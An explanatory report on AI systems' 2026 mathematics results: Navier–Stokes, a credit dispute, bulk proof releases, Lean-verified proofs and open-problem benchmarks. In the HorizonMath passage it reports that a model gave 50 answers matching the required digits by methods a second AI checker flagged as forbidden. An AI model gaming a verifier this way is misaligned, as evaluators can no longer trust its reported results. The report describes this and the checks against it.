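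Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the computing for the run cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the agents produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens were for Navier–Stokes and would cost $6.5 million at the same price.

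### How it was checked and where it stands

Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (9 September 2026) noted that both teams relied on Lean. Mathematicians still had to confirm that OpenAI's formal statement matched the one in Fefferman's description, and to understand why the proof worked.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University did much of the second job. In September they rewrote the construction of the vortex in a more accessible form in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026). They called OpenAI's work a major advance and claimed no original mathematics. Part I alone is longer than OpenAI's whole manuscript. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* covers the ripples. On 27 November they released *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, a self-contained proof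 that replaces several stages of the original with new arguments. This supports the result more strongly than a second reading of the original would, because a mistake in one of the replaced stages would not carry over.

OpenAI's result did not settle whether a fluid can blow up without any outside force, which was the question most experts had in mind. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof that it can. They said that Claude had found the proof under their guidance, according to *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026). Lei and Ren describe the solution as a flow that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Zero counts as a smooth force, so this result would answer the prize question even without OpenAI's.

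Nobody will receive the prize soon, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require that a solution be published in a recognised outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money.

### The dispute over credit

In his 7 September statement, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had sent its prompt "after information about our work had reached OpenAI". According to Scientific American, he also alleged that the company had adopted the method he and Alpöge were using. Awan (2026) writes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that the two mathematicians had also put drafts of their work into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and said he did not get an immediate answer. He stressed that he did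 not know whether anyone had used their data.

OpenAI agrees with part of this. It says that a rumour prompted its effort, and that it later realised the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. But it denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. At first it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. In a later update quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training.

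The mathematics is consistent with OpenAI's denial but does not prove it. OpenAI's Euler result needs no force, so its agents could not have got it just by copying the pair's proof, which uses one. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a strategy similar to theirs, but the official problem includes the version with a force, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their ideas. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found those papers without a leak. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also traced the strategy to published work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

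OpenAI's update is the company's own account of its system, and it covers the two months in which Buckmaster and Alpöge made their breakthrough but not the whole year of their project. There is no public evidence that OpenAI took their private work, but no independent examination has ruled it out.

Buckmaster and OpenAI also disagree about the offer that followed. OpenAI says it thought the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, so it contacted them to propose a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. Buckmaster says one proposal was that he write the paper presenting OpenAI's result. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

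Both teams owed much to earlier work. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. An early version of OpenAI's paper names neither of them in its history of the problem, although the paper cited them by 10 September. Mathematicians routinely build on published ideas, so the machine's achievement is still real. But it is evidence that OpenAI's system can complete an approach that people began, which is a different ability from finding the approach.

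### Evidence of autonomy

Autonomy is how much of the work a machine did without human ideas, hints or selection. In its account, OpenAI describes no mathematical ideas that its staff gave the agents, and says the later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. But people decided, as the head of a research team would, when to abandon the other problems, which earlier solution to pass on, and when to combine the groups' insights.

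The rumour may also have helped. It gave OpenAI a reason to think that such problems were within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing, though it gave the agents no information about how to prove anything. Even a vague hint that a problem is within reach can matter, which is why Barreto and Price worded their prompts to make Erdős problems seem easier.

Lean cannot detect any of this, so a convincing demonstration of autonomy would need other records. Before the run, the developers would have to register the problem, the model version, the date of its latest training data, and what they knew about other people's progress. Afterwards they would publish every prompt, the time of each human intervention, the papers the agents opened, and the problems on which the system failed. OpenAI said it tried all the open Millennium Prize problems, but it moved agents off the others early, so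 one success in six is not a fair measure of its success rate.

Some parts of such a record are easier to provide than others. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent each other 2.7 million messages. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person 7,500 hours, so outsiders would have to search or sample the logs. The staff's prompts are presumably far fewer. OpenAI says it offered to show all of them to Buckmaster and Alpöge, but it has only summarised them publicly. Training data is the hardest part to examine from outside. The simplest safeguard is to use a model whose training ended before anyone had typed the relevant ideas into the company's products. OpenAI could not offer that in September because it was still training its model while the agents worked.

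## Solutions released in bulk

OpenAI also released solutions in batches, ten in August 2026 and 372 in October. For the October batch it stated how many problems its model had tried, so outsiders could calculate a success rate.

### Ten results in August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. An unreleased version of the model Astra found the arguments. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

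Ehrhart's volume conjecture is one of the easiest to state. If a shape in the plane has no dents and its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates, its area is at most 9/2. The triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has this maximum area, and its centre of mass is (0, 0). The conjecture gives the corresponding maximum volume in any number of dimensions, and the model proved it for all of them.

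OpenAI put the cost of the computing needed to solve "these problems" at roughly $2,000, at the public price of its model Sol. Willison (2026) took this to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, but it could also be the total for all ten. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, confirmed that the company had tried other major problems and failed, but did not say how many.

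Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable 5, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. The two models found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture, so Fable was probably not repeating OpenAI's proofs. Gary Marcus had complained that OpenAI did not run a control group, such as an existing model working on the same list. Alpöge's experiment partly fills that gap and suggests that Astra was a smaller advance on existing models than the announcement implied. But it doesn't measure Fable's success rate on open problems in general, because OpenAI had already found that these ten could be solved cheaply.

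### 372 results in October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, one group per problem. They cover 17 areas of mathematics and related fields, according to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026). OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The table combines this figure with the percentages Leech and colleagues give for the 372 problems.

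| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any announced result | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Solution in special cases | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |

The model produced at least a partial solution to about one problem in eleven and a full solution to about one in seventeen. Whether a solution counts as full or partial depends partly on how someone words the problem. A proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, for example, completely solves one named conjecture but is only a step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

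These rates also apply only to a particular budget. Leech and colleagues report that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which they guess very roughly cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem with a result, far less than it spent on Navier–Stokes.

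OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If so, people contributed very little beyond choosing the problems. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check whether the prompts for the other 362 contained hints, or whether someone rewrote them after earlier attempts failed.

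Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and revised another 14, *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports, citing Retraction Watch. Leech and colleagues do not consider this total of 17, or 2.4%, alarming, since new proofs in difficult areas often need repairs. But the total is a minimum, because specialists had barely begun to read the collection.

Errors are most likely to survive in manuscripts without a complete formal proof, and some of the most important results were in that group. The release includes two results on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about equations called elliptic curves. They apply to almost all members of certain families of these curves, and 机器之心 lists neither as formalized. Some of the manuscripts also depend on each other. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number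 coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The 62-page proof relies on two other results from the release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot, is about how hard it is to find approximate answers to a puzzle with many variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. Every rule in the puzzle links two variables, and for each value of one, it allows only one value of the other.

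Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* take values from 0 to 4, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 4. Three rules require *y* to be one more than *x*, *z* to be one more than *y*, and *x* to be one more than *z*. Together, the rules would make *x* three more than itself, which is impossible, so at most two of them can hold at once.

If all the rules in a puzzle can hold together, a solution is easy to find. A computer tries each value for one variable and follows the rules from there to all the others. If even 1% of the rules have to be broken, this method fails, because the computer has no way to identify which rules to ignore. The conjecture is that telling puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold together from puzzles in which no more than 1% can is "NP-hard" when the variables have enough possible values, and that the same is true for any percentages closer to 100 and 0. An NP-hard problem is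 at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems.

The conjecture matters because it would set limits for many problems that are more practical. One of them, Max Cut, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture would also make it NP-hard to improve even slightly on the best general technique for a whole range of optimization problems.

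OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and the proof comes with a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years and is married to Aaronson, found the written proof impossible to read without AI help. The paper cites earlier work without explaining why it applies, even though known results seem to rule that out. When she asked Astra for the main properties of one component, it had to piece them together from claims scattered through the paper.

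Moshkovitz could still see something new in the proof. Proofs of this kind encode a possible solution with a lot of redundancy, so that checking a few symbols can show whether the whole is close to a valid encoding. Researchers had mostly used a few well-known codes, but the model invented another, with a recursive construction that Moshkovitz called "alien craziness". She also noted that the release proves the limits for Max Cut and similar problems without using the conjecture.

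### Zeros of the zeta function

The zeta function connects the prime numbers with ordinary addition. For a number *s* greater than 1, it is the infinite sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Multiplying together 1/(1 − 1/*p*ˢ) for every prime *p* gives the same value, which is why the function contains information about primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* is called the real part. A zero is a value of *s* at which the function equals 0. Apart from some well-understood ones, all the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that the real part of each of these remaining zeros is exactly 1/2.

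The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. Each zero adds a wave to the error in a good formula for estimating the number of primes below *x*. The wave's height grows roughly like *x* raised to the zero's real part, so the zeros furthest to the right add the most error. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a sliver at the edge of the region, and that sliver gets thinner further up.

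OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros are symmetric around 1/2, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the result rules out a quarter of the region where they could lie. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, the result limits the error in estimating that number to about 10³⁵, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10²⁰.

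The result also covers a wider family, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe primes that leave a given remainder, such as 3 when divided by 10. Tim Santens, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a theorem "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues add that the result did not come from the standard procedure used for most of the release, and they suspect that it took much more computing. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a misformalization is unlikely.

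### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis replaced 7/8 with 1/2, the best possible value. He released the Lean code on 20 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary mathematical language had run to more than 250,000 pages. Checking the proof by reading it was therefore impractical.

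The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any result of this kind eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four and certifies the proof as correct:

1. **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** The statement is part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
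2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained identical copies of the full proof.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and uses nothing but Mathlib. Comparator and another program both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

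On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled and that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. He also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so no one had changed a definition in the library to make the theorem easier to prove. The independent kernel nanoda checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes.

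The kernel bugs discovered in the summer made the fourth question more pressing than a year earlier. Joachim Breitner had responded to them by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that he had only just finished it when the Riemann proof appeared. Using several checkers protects against a bug in one of them, and a verified checker is less likely to have such a bug.

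By coincidence, a traditional, human-written proof attempt appeared on the same day, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Specialists can take months to judge a draft like that. Alpöge's proof is more than 250 times as long in ordinary mathematical language, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities were confident after one day that it was correct.

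Alpöge, a number theorist, guided Claude repeatedly over several months, so the result is much weaker evidence of autonomy than the October proofs that came from one prompt. The theorem is more famous than any of those, however.

### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December Anthropic released an answer to a decades-old open question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) contrasts the answer's five pages with a century of research.

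The question concerns linear operators, which are the infinite-dimensional version of matrices. A matrix of complex numbers always has at least one line through the origin whose points it sends to points on the same line. Such a line is called an invariant subspace. In infinite dimensions there may be no such line. For example, the operator that moves every entry of an infinite list of numbers one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front has no invariant line. But it does have a larger invariant subspace, the set of all lists that begin with 0, because moving such a list to the right gives another list that begins with 0.

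The problem asks whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, the single point zero and the whole space. Bounded means that there is a limit to how much the operator can stretch anything, and closed means that the subspace contains the limit of any converging sequence of its points. A Hilbert space has distances and angles as in ordinary geometry. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without such subspaces in Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not make sense, but their examples left the question open for Hilbert spaces.

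An internal Claude model found an operator on a Hilbert space that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. The Lean version of the proof has only 3,753 lines.

Given the earlier examples, the formal proof would have established only something already known if its statement had allowed a Banach space. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced every definition in the statement and confirmed that it refers to a Hilbert space. The auditors then rebuilt the proof from its source files, and three separate checkers accepted it.

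The auditors also tried to make the check fail by deleting the word "closed", without which the theorem would be false. Applying the operator repeatedly to any nonzero point and taking all finite combinations of the results always gives an invariant subspace that is too small to fill the whole space, although it may not be closed. Lean correctly rejected the proof of the altered theorem.

The new theorem contradicts two preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo, which claimed that every such operator has an invariant subspace. The formal proof makes it very likely that the preprints are wrong. Unlike the Riemann proof, this one is short enough for people to study, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a detailed explanation of the construction.

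### Is AI only good at finding counterexamples?

The invariant subspace result, the Jacobian map and the unit distance construction each refuted a general statement or showed that the answer to a question was no. Some sceptics conclude that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. This is plausible, because a computer can try many candidates and one counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture, while proving a true conjecture may require a theory that nobody has developed.

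By two counts, however, most of the 372 results in the October release are general proofs. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples, or 21%. 机器之心 used a rough keyword search and found only about 50 groups whose abstracts mention a disproof or a counterexample. In August, at least six of the ten results concerned every object of some kind, such as every sphere packing or every two-player quantum game. The proofs of Unique Games and the Riemann hypothesis are not counterexamples either.

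The word "counterexample" also covers very different achievements. Anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample with arithmetic once they have the three polynomials. Someone who proposes an operator on a Hilbert space must also give a general proof that none of the space's infinitely many nontrivial closed subspaces is invariant under it.

A weaker form of the objection is that AI is *better* at refuting conjectures than at proving them. The 21% alone is not enough to tell whether this is true, because nobody knows how many of OpenAI's 4,000 problems concern false statements. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conjectures are false, and a model refutes 20 of them and proves 80 of the true ones. Only a fifth of its results are counterexamples, but it has refuted 20% of the false conjectures and proved less than 9% of the true ones.

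Comparing AI with people avoids part of this difficulty, since people face a similar mixture of true and false conjectures. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) compared the two on the 300 most-discussed open problems. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous ten years. The difference is small, but it goes against the objection.

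### Counting the famous problems

djbinder also measured the pace of progress. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year and the record for a single year was four.

The ranking depends on how often papers mention each problem. Mathematicians chose what to write about without knowing which problems AI would solve, so nobody could tailor the list to AI's successes. The list also has exactly 100 problems, which gives a fixed denominator for the share solved.

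But mentions measure fame better than difficulty. A problem with a memorable name is easier to count than one that every author describes differently, and problems in a field that publishes many papers tend to get more mentions than those in a small one. Papers also mention some conjectures mainly because other theorems assume them, as happened for decades with the Riemann hypothesis. The list may also leave out some earlier successes, because a problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions as an open problem than one that stayed open until 2026. Counting them could narrow the gap between 2026 and the earlier years, but probably not by much, since the new total is eight times the previous annual record and took half as long.

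The share is lower among the problems ranked most important. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranked problems by combining language models' pairwise comparisons. Leech and colleagues report that the October release included apparent proofs for 90 of those 500, or 18%. ProofAtlas warns that its list is not an expert consensus, and the models may misjudge importance in similar ways.

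Neither percentage contradicts OpenAI's 9.3%, which covers one model's results on a long list of problems, with a few hours of computing for a typical result. djbinder's 32% covers everything that people and AI systems achieved on 100 famous problems in half a year, including results that took far more computing or months of expert guidance.

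## Benchmarks made of open problems

A benchmark of open problems allows models to be compared, because its designers fix the problems, budget and instructions in advance and report the failures as well as the successes. The October results that Leech and colleagues analysed come from one model and about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had picked, so they cannot show how another model would have done under the same conditions.

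In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao listed four weaknesses of the evidence from announcements: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unknown amounts of human help, and solutions that may already be partly in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* adds that different models rarely attempt the same problems. A fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and a published agent that works without human hints remove all of these weaknesses except the overlap with earlier literature. Choosing open problems largely prevents that overlap, at least until somebody solves them.

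An open problem has no answer key, so some designers choose problems whose answer is an object that a program can check. Others ask for a formal proof in Lean.

### Answers that a program can check

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, a property researchers call the generator-verifier gap. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 such problems.

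One of them concerns Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Two Latin squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every possible pair of symbols. Here is such an overlay for two squares that use the symbols 0, 1 and 2. The first digit of each pair comes from one square and the second digit from the other:

```
00 11 22
12 20 01
21 02 10
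```

A Latin square is a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. Two Latin squares of the same size are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every possible pair of symbols, which is nine pairs for squares with three symbols. HorizonMath asks for three Latin squares with ten symbols, each orthogonal to the other two. A verifier, the program that checks a proposed answer, needs to look at only 300 pairs, but nobody has found three such squares or proved that they cannot exist.

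Most HorizonMath problems ask for a closed form, an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can otherwise only approximate to more and more decimal places. One such number, about 1.77425, comes from an integral in a calculation about spinors, which physicists use to describe particles such as electrons. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the formula Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits.

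The verifier accepts a formula that agrees to 20 digits, or to fewer if the reference value is less precise. Such agreement is strong evidence but not a proof. The number e^(π√163), for example, is within a trillionth of a whole number but is not one. For the spinor integral, Wang and colleagues also give a derivation.

A model could also match the digits by calculating the integral numerically instead of finding a formula, so a second AI model checks each answer for forbidden methods. When run in Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol solved ten problems within the rules and gave another 50 answers that matched the digits but that the second model flagged.

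GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, has the best result so far, with 13 of the 113 problems solved. It solved seven of the ten problems that have known answers and serve to calibrate the test, and six of the 103 unsolved problems, or about 6%. Experts verified all six solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro had already found three of them, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models found none.

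### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a similar benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and each has its own verifier. An editorial board including Thomas Bloom and Daniel Litt sorted the problems into four levels of significance. A "Moderately Interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two teams have worked on it. A solution to a "Breakthrough" problem would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

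One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square grid with 668 rows, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians believe that such grids exist for every multiple of four, and 668 was the smallest for which nobody had found one. A computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are far too many possible grids to search through them all.

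This design excludes most of mathematics, because most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that AI may also turn out to be especially good at the problems that remain. Some of these problems probably have no solution, and a verifier that checks whether an object has the required properties cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI roughly guesses that between 10% and 40% of its problems are impossible to solve in the required form, so even a perfect solver might solve only 30 to 45 problems out of 50.

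Verifiers can also be faulty. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might not recognise a correct solution. In September it removed a third because the smallest counterexample might be too large for the verifier to check.

Deciding who solved a problem proved difficult too. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first AI solution settled a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove in several attempts. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it decided the conjecture had not been notable enough. In August it marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, but only provisionally, because the announcement credited three people as well as Claude. The day before, it had credited people with solving a problem about a polynomial whose roots have an unusual symmetry group, M₂₃, though one of the solvers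 had said that it would be practically impossible to clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI's.

On 16 September Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", to the first two and applied it to several problems. The label is for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that the AI did not solve by itself. Epoch AI runs each new model four times on every problem but publishes no percentage scores, because it retires a problem once somebody has solved it. In June it stopped displaying failed attempts on its website. The benchmark therefore shows more clearly which problems AI has helped to solve than how often a given model succeeds.

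### Conjectures to prove or disprove

A benchmark based on Lean can include any conjecture that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions. The model receives the formal statement and must prove it or its negation, so it can score on false conjectures as well as true ones. A task is unsolvable only if the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms, which is probably rare.

The disadvantage is that the score also measures skill at formalizing, so a model that finds the right argument but runs out of money while formalizing it scores nothing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance problem as an example. A model's proof took 18 pages, but a later formalization took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that was missing from Mathlib.

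Adamczewski's benchmark, OEIS Open, is named after the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where contributors record conjectures as well as sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues had collected 2,649 open conjectures from the encyclopedia and asked Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting and suitable for automatic proof but not famous. Adamczewski used 492 of these. Each model had one attempt and $50 of computing per conjecture, and worked through an agent with little more than a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining time and money.

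Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, or 30%, by SafeVerify's count. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. The much more elaborate AlphaProof Nexus had resolved only 44 of the same conjectures, or 9%, at a similar cost per solution. Adamczewski takes this as a sign that a capable model does better with simple tools than with a human-designed search procedure. But AlphaProof Nexus used an older version of Gemini, and two or three months separated it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so newer models may explain much of the difference. Tests that changed only the agent are better evidence for simple tools, since neither a library of 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more complex agent improved the results.

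The conjectures Opus 4.8 resolved cost an average of $10 each. If all 345 of its failed attempts used the full $50, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solution. The $127 figure is more relevant to someone who has a list of conjectures and can't tell which are easy.

### What a larger budget buys

Adamczewski also tested models on a random subset of 100 conjectures with $200 for each. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%, a few points more than the previous generation of models. With 100 conjectures, chance can easily move a score by five points, so this lead may not be real.

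One of the conjectures shows what the extra money can buy. It concerns the remainders left when the numbers 2¹ − 1, 2² − 2, 2³ − 3 and so on are divided by a fixed whole number *n*. For *n* = 3, the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 12 leave remainders 1, 2, 2 and 0, so every possible remainder has appeared after four terms. In 2013 the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that the number of terms needed is always less than 2(*p* − 1), where *p* is the *n*th prime. The third prime is 5, so for *n* = 3 the limit is 8.

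Fable 5 proved that the conjecture fails at *n* = 550,172. Sun's limit there is at most 17,135,926, but the remainder 63,945 does not appear before term 17,135,927. The solution cost $56, so the attempt would have failed under a $50 cap unless the model had worked more economically. Agents can see their remaining budget, which may affect how they spend it.

Success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, going from $50 to $200 adds about six points. Adamczewski expects the best models to resolve about 216 of the 492 conjectures at $200, compared with the 147 that Opus 4.8 resolved at $50. The larger budget would account for less than half of that 14-point difference, and newer models and sampling variation would account for the rest.

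The same trend makes further progress expensive. If raising the cap from $200 to $2,000 lifted Fable 5 from 44 to 54 of the 100 conjectures, each of the 46 remaining failures would cost up to $1,800 more, or $82,800 in all, so each of the ten additional solutions would cost over $8,000. The curve had not clearly flattened at $200, but nobody has tested whether it continues to $2,000.

### Erdős problems chosen for interest

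Bloom had criticised people for treating his very uneven database as a benchmark. For *FrontierMath Erdős* he chose the 68 open conjectures he considered the most difficult and interesting. Each had to be one whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The choice reflects his tastes. Seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairs all have different sums, so one new idea might settle several conjectures at once.

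Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none, and neither did Claude Fable 5 or 5.1.

One of Astra's two successes concerns the primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers. Adding every pair of different numbers from the set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and four primes (2, 3, 5 and 7) divide at least one of these sums. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that for a set of *n* numbers, the count of such primes grows at least as fast as log *n*. Astra proved that the count grows at least as fast as √*n*. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this raises the guaranteed count from about 14 to 1,000.

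The score leaves out a third problem that Astra solved, because the solution went over budget. Every selection of numbers from the set {1, 2, 4, 8} has a different sum, and the same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. He later called this "perhaps my first serious problem", and it is probably the oldest of his open problems. Astra proved that the answer is no, since suitable sets exist however small the fraction. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and the test software assumed prices about half as high as the real ones. At the real prices the solution cost $405, which was $105 over budget.

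Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agents. These attempts did not follow the benchmark's rules, but they show how much the outcome depends on spending and luck. The table lists the five problems that Astra solved at least once, counting the original run.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
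| 1 | How small can the largest member be if all selections have different sums? | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part almost needs only two? | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs? | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
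| 571 | How fast can the number of links grow in a network that avoids a given two-colour pattern? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A single attempt would probably have missed problems 548 and 571. But 172 attempts on most of the remaining conjectures solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run.

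In September, Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs on such problems as "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, the results page of *FrontierMath Erdős* listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. OpenAI's October release had settled many of them at once.

### Using AI judges

Many open problems ask for neither a checkable object nor a statement that is easy to formalize. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes 82 such problems from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics, and uses AI models to judge the answers. The problems range from some about a year old to Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Seven models each had up to twelve hours per problem and no internet access. Four of them then independently judged every answer, including their own.

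On average, the judges considered GPT-6 Astra to have solved 14.0% of the 82 problems. The table gives each judge's count and the average as a percentage.

| Model | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7% |
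| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.1% |
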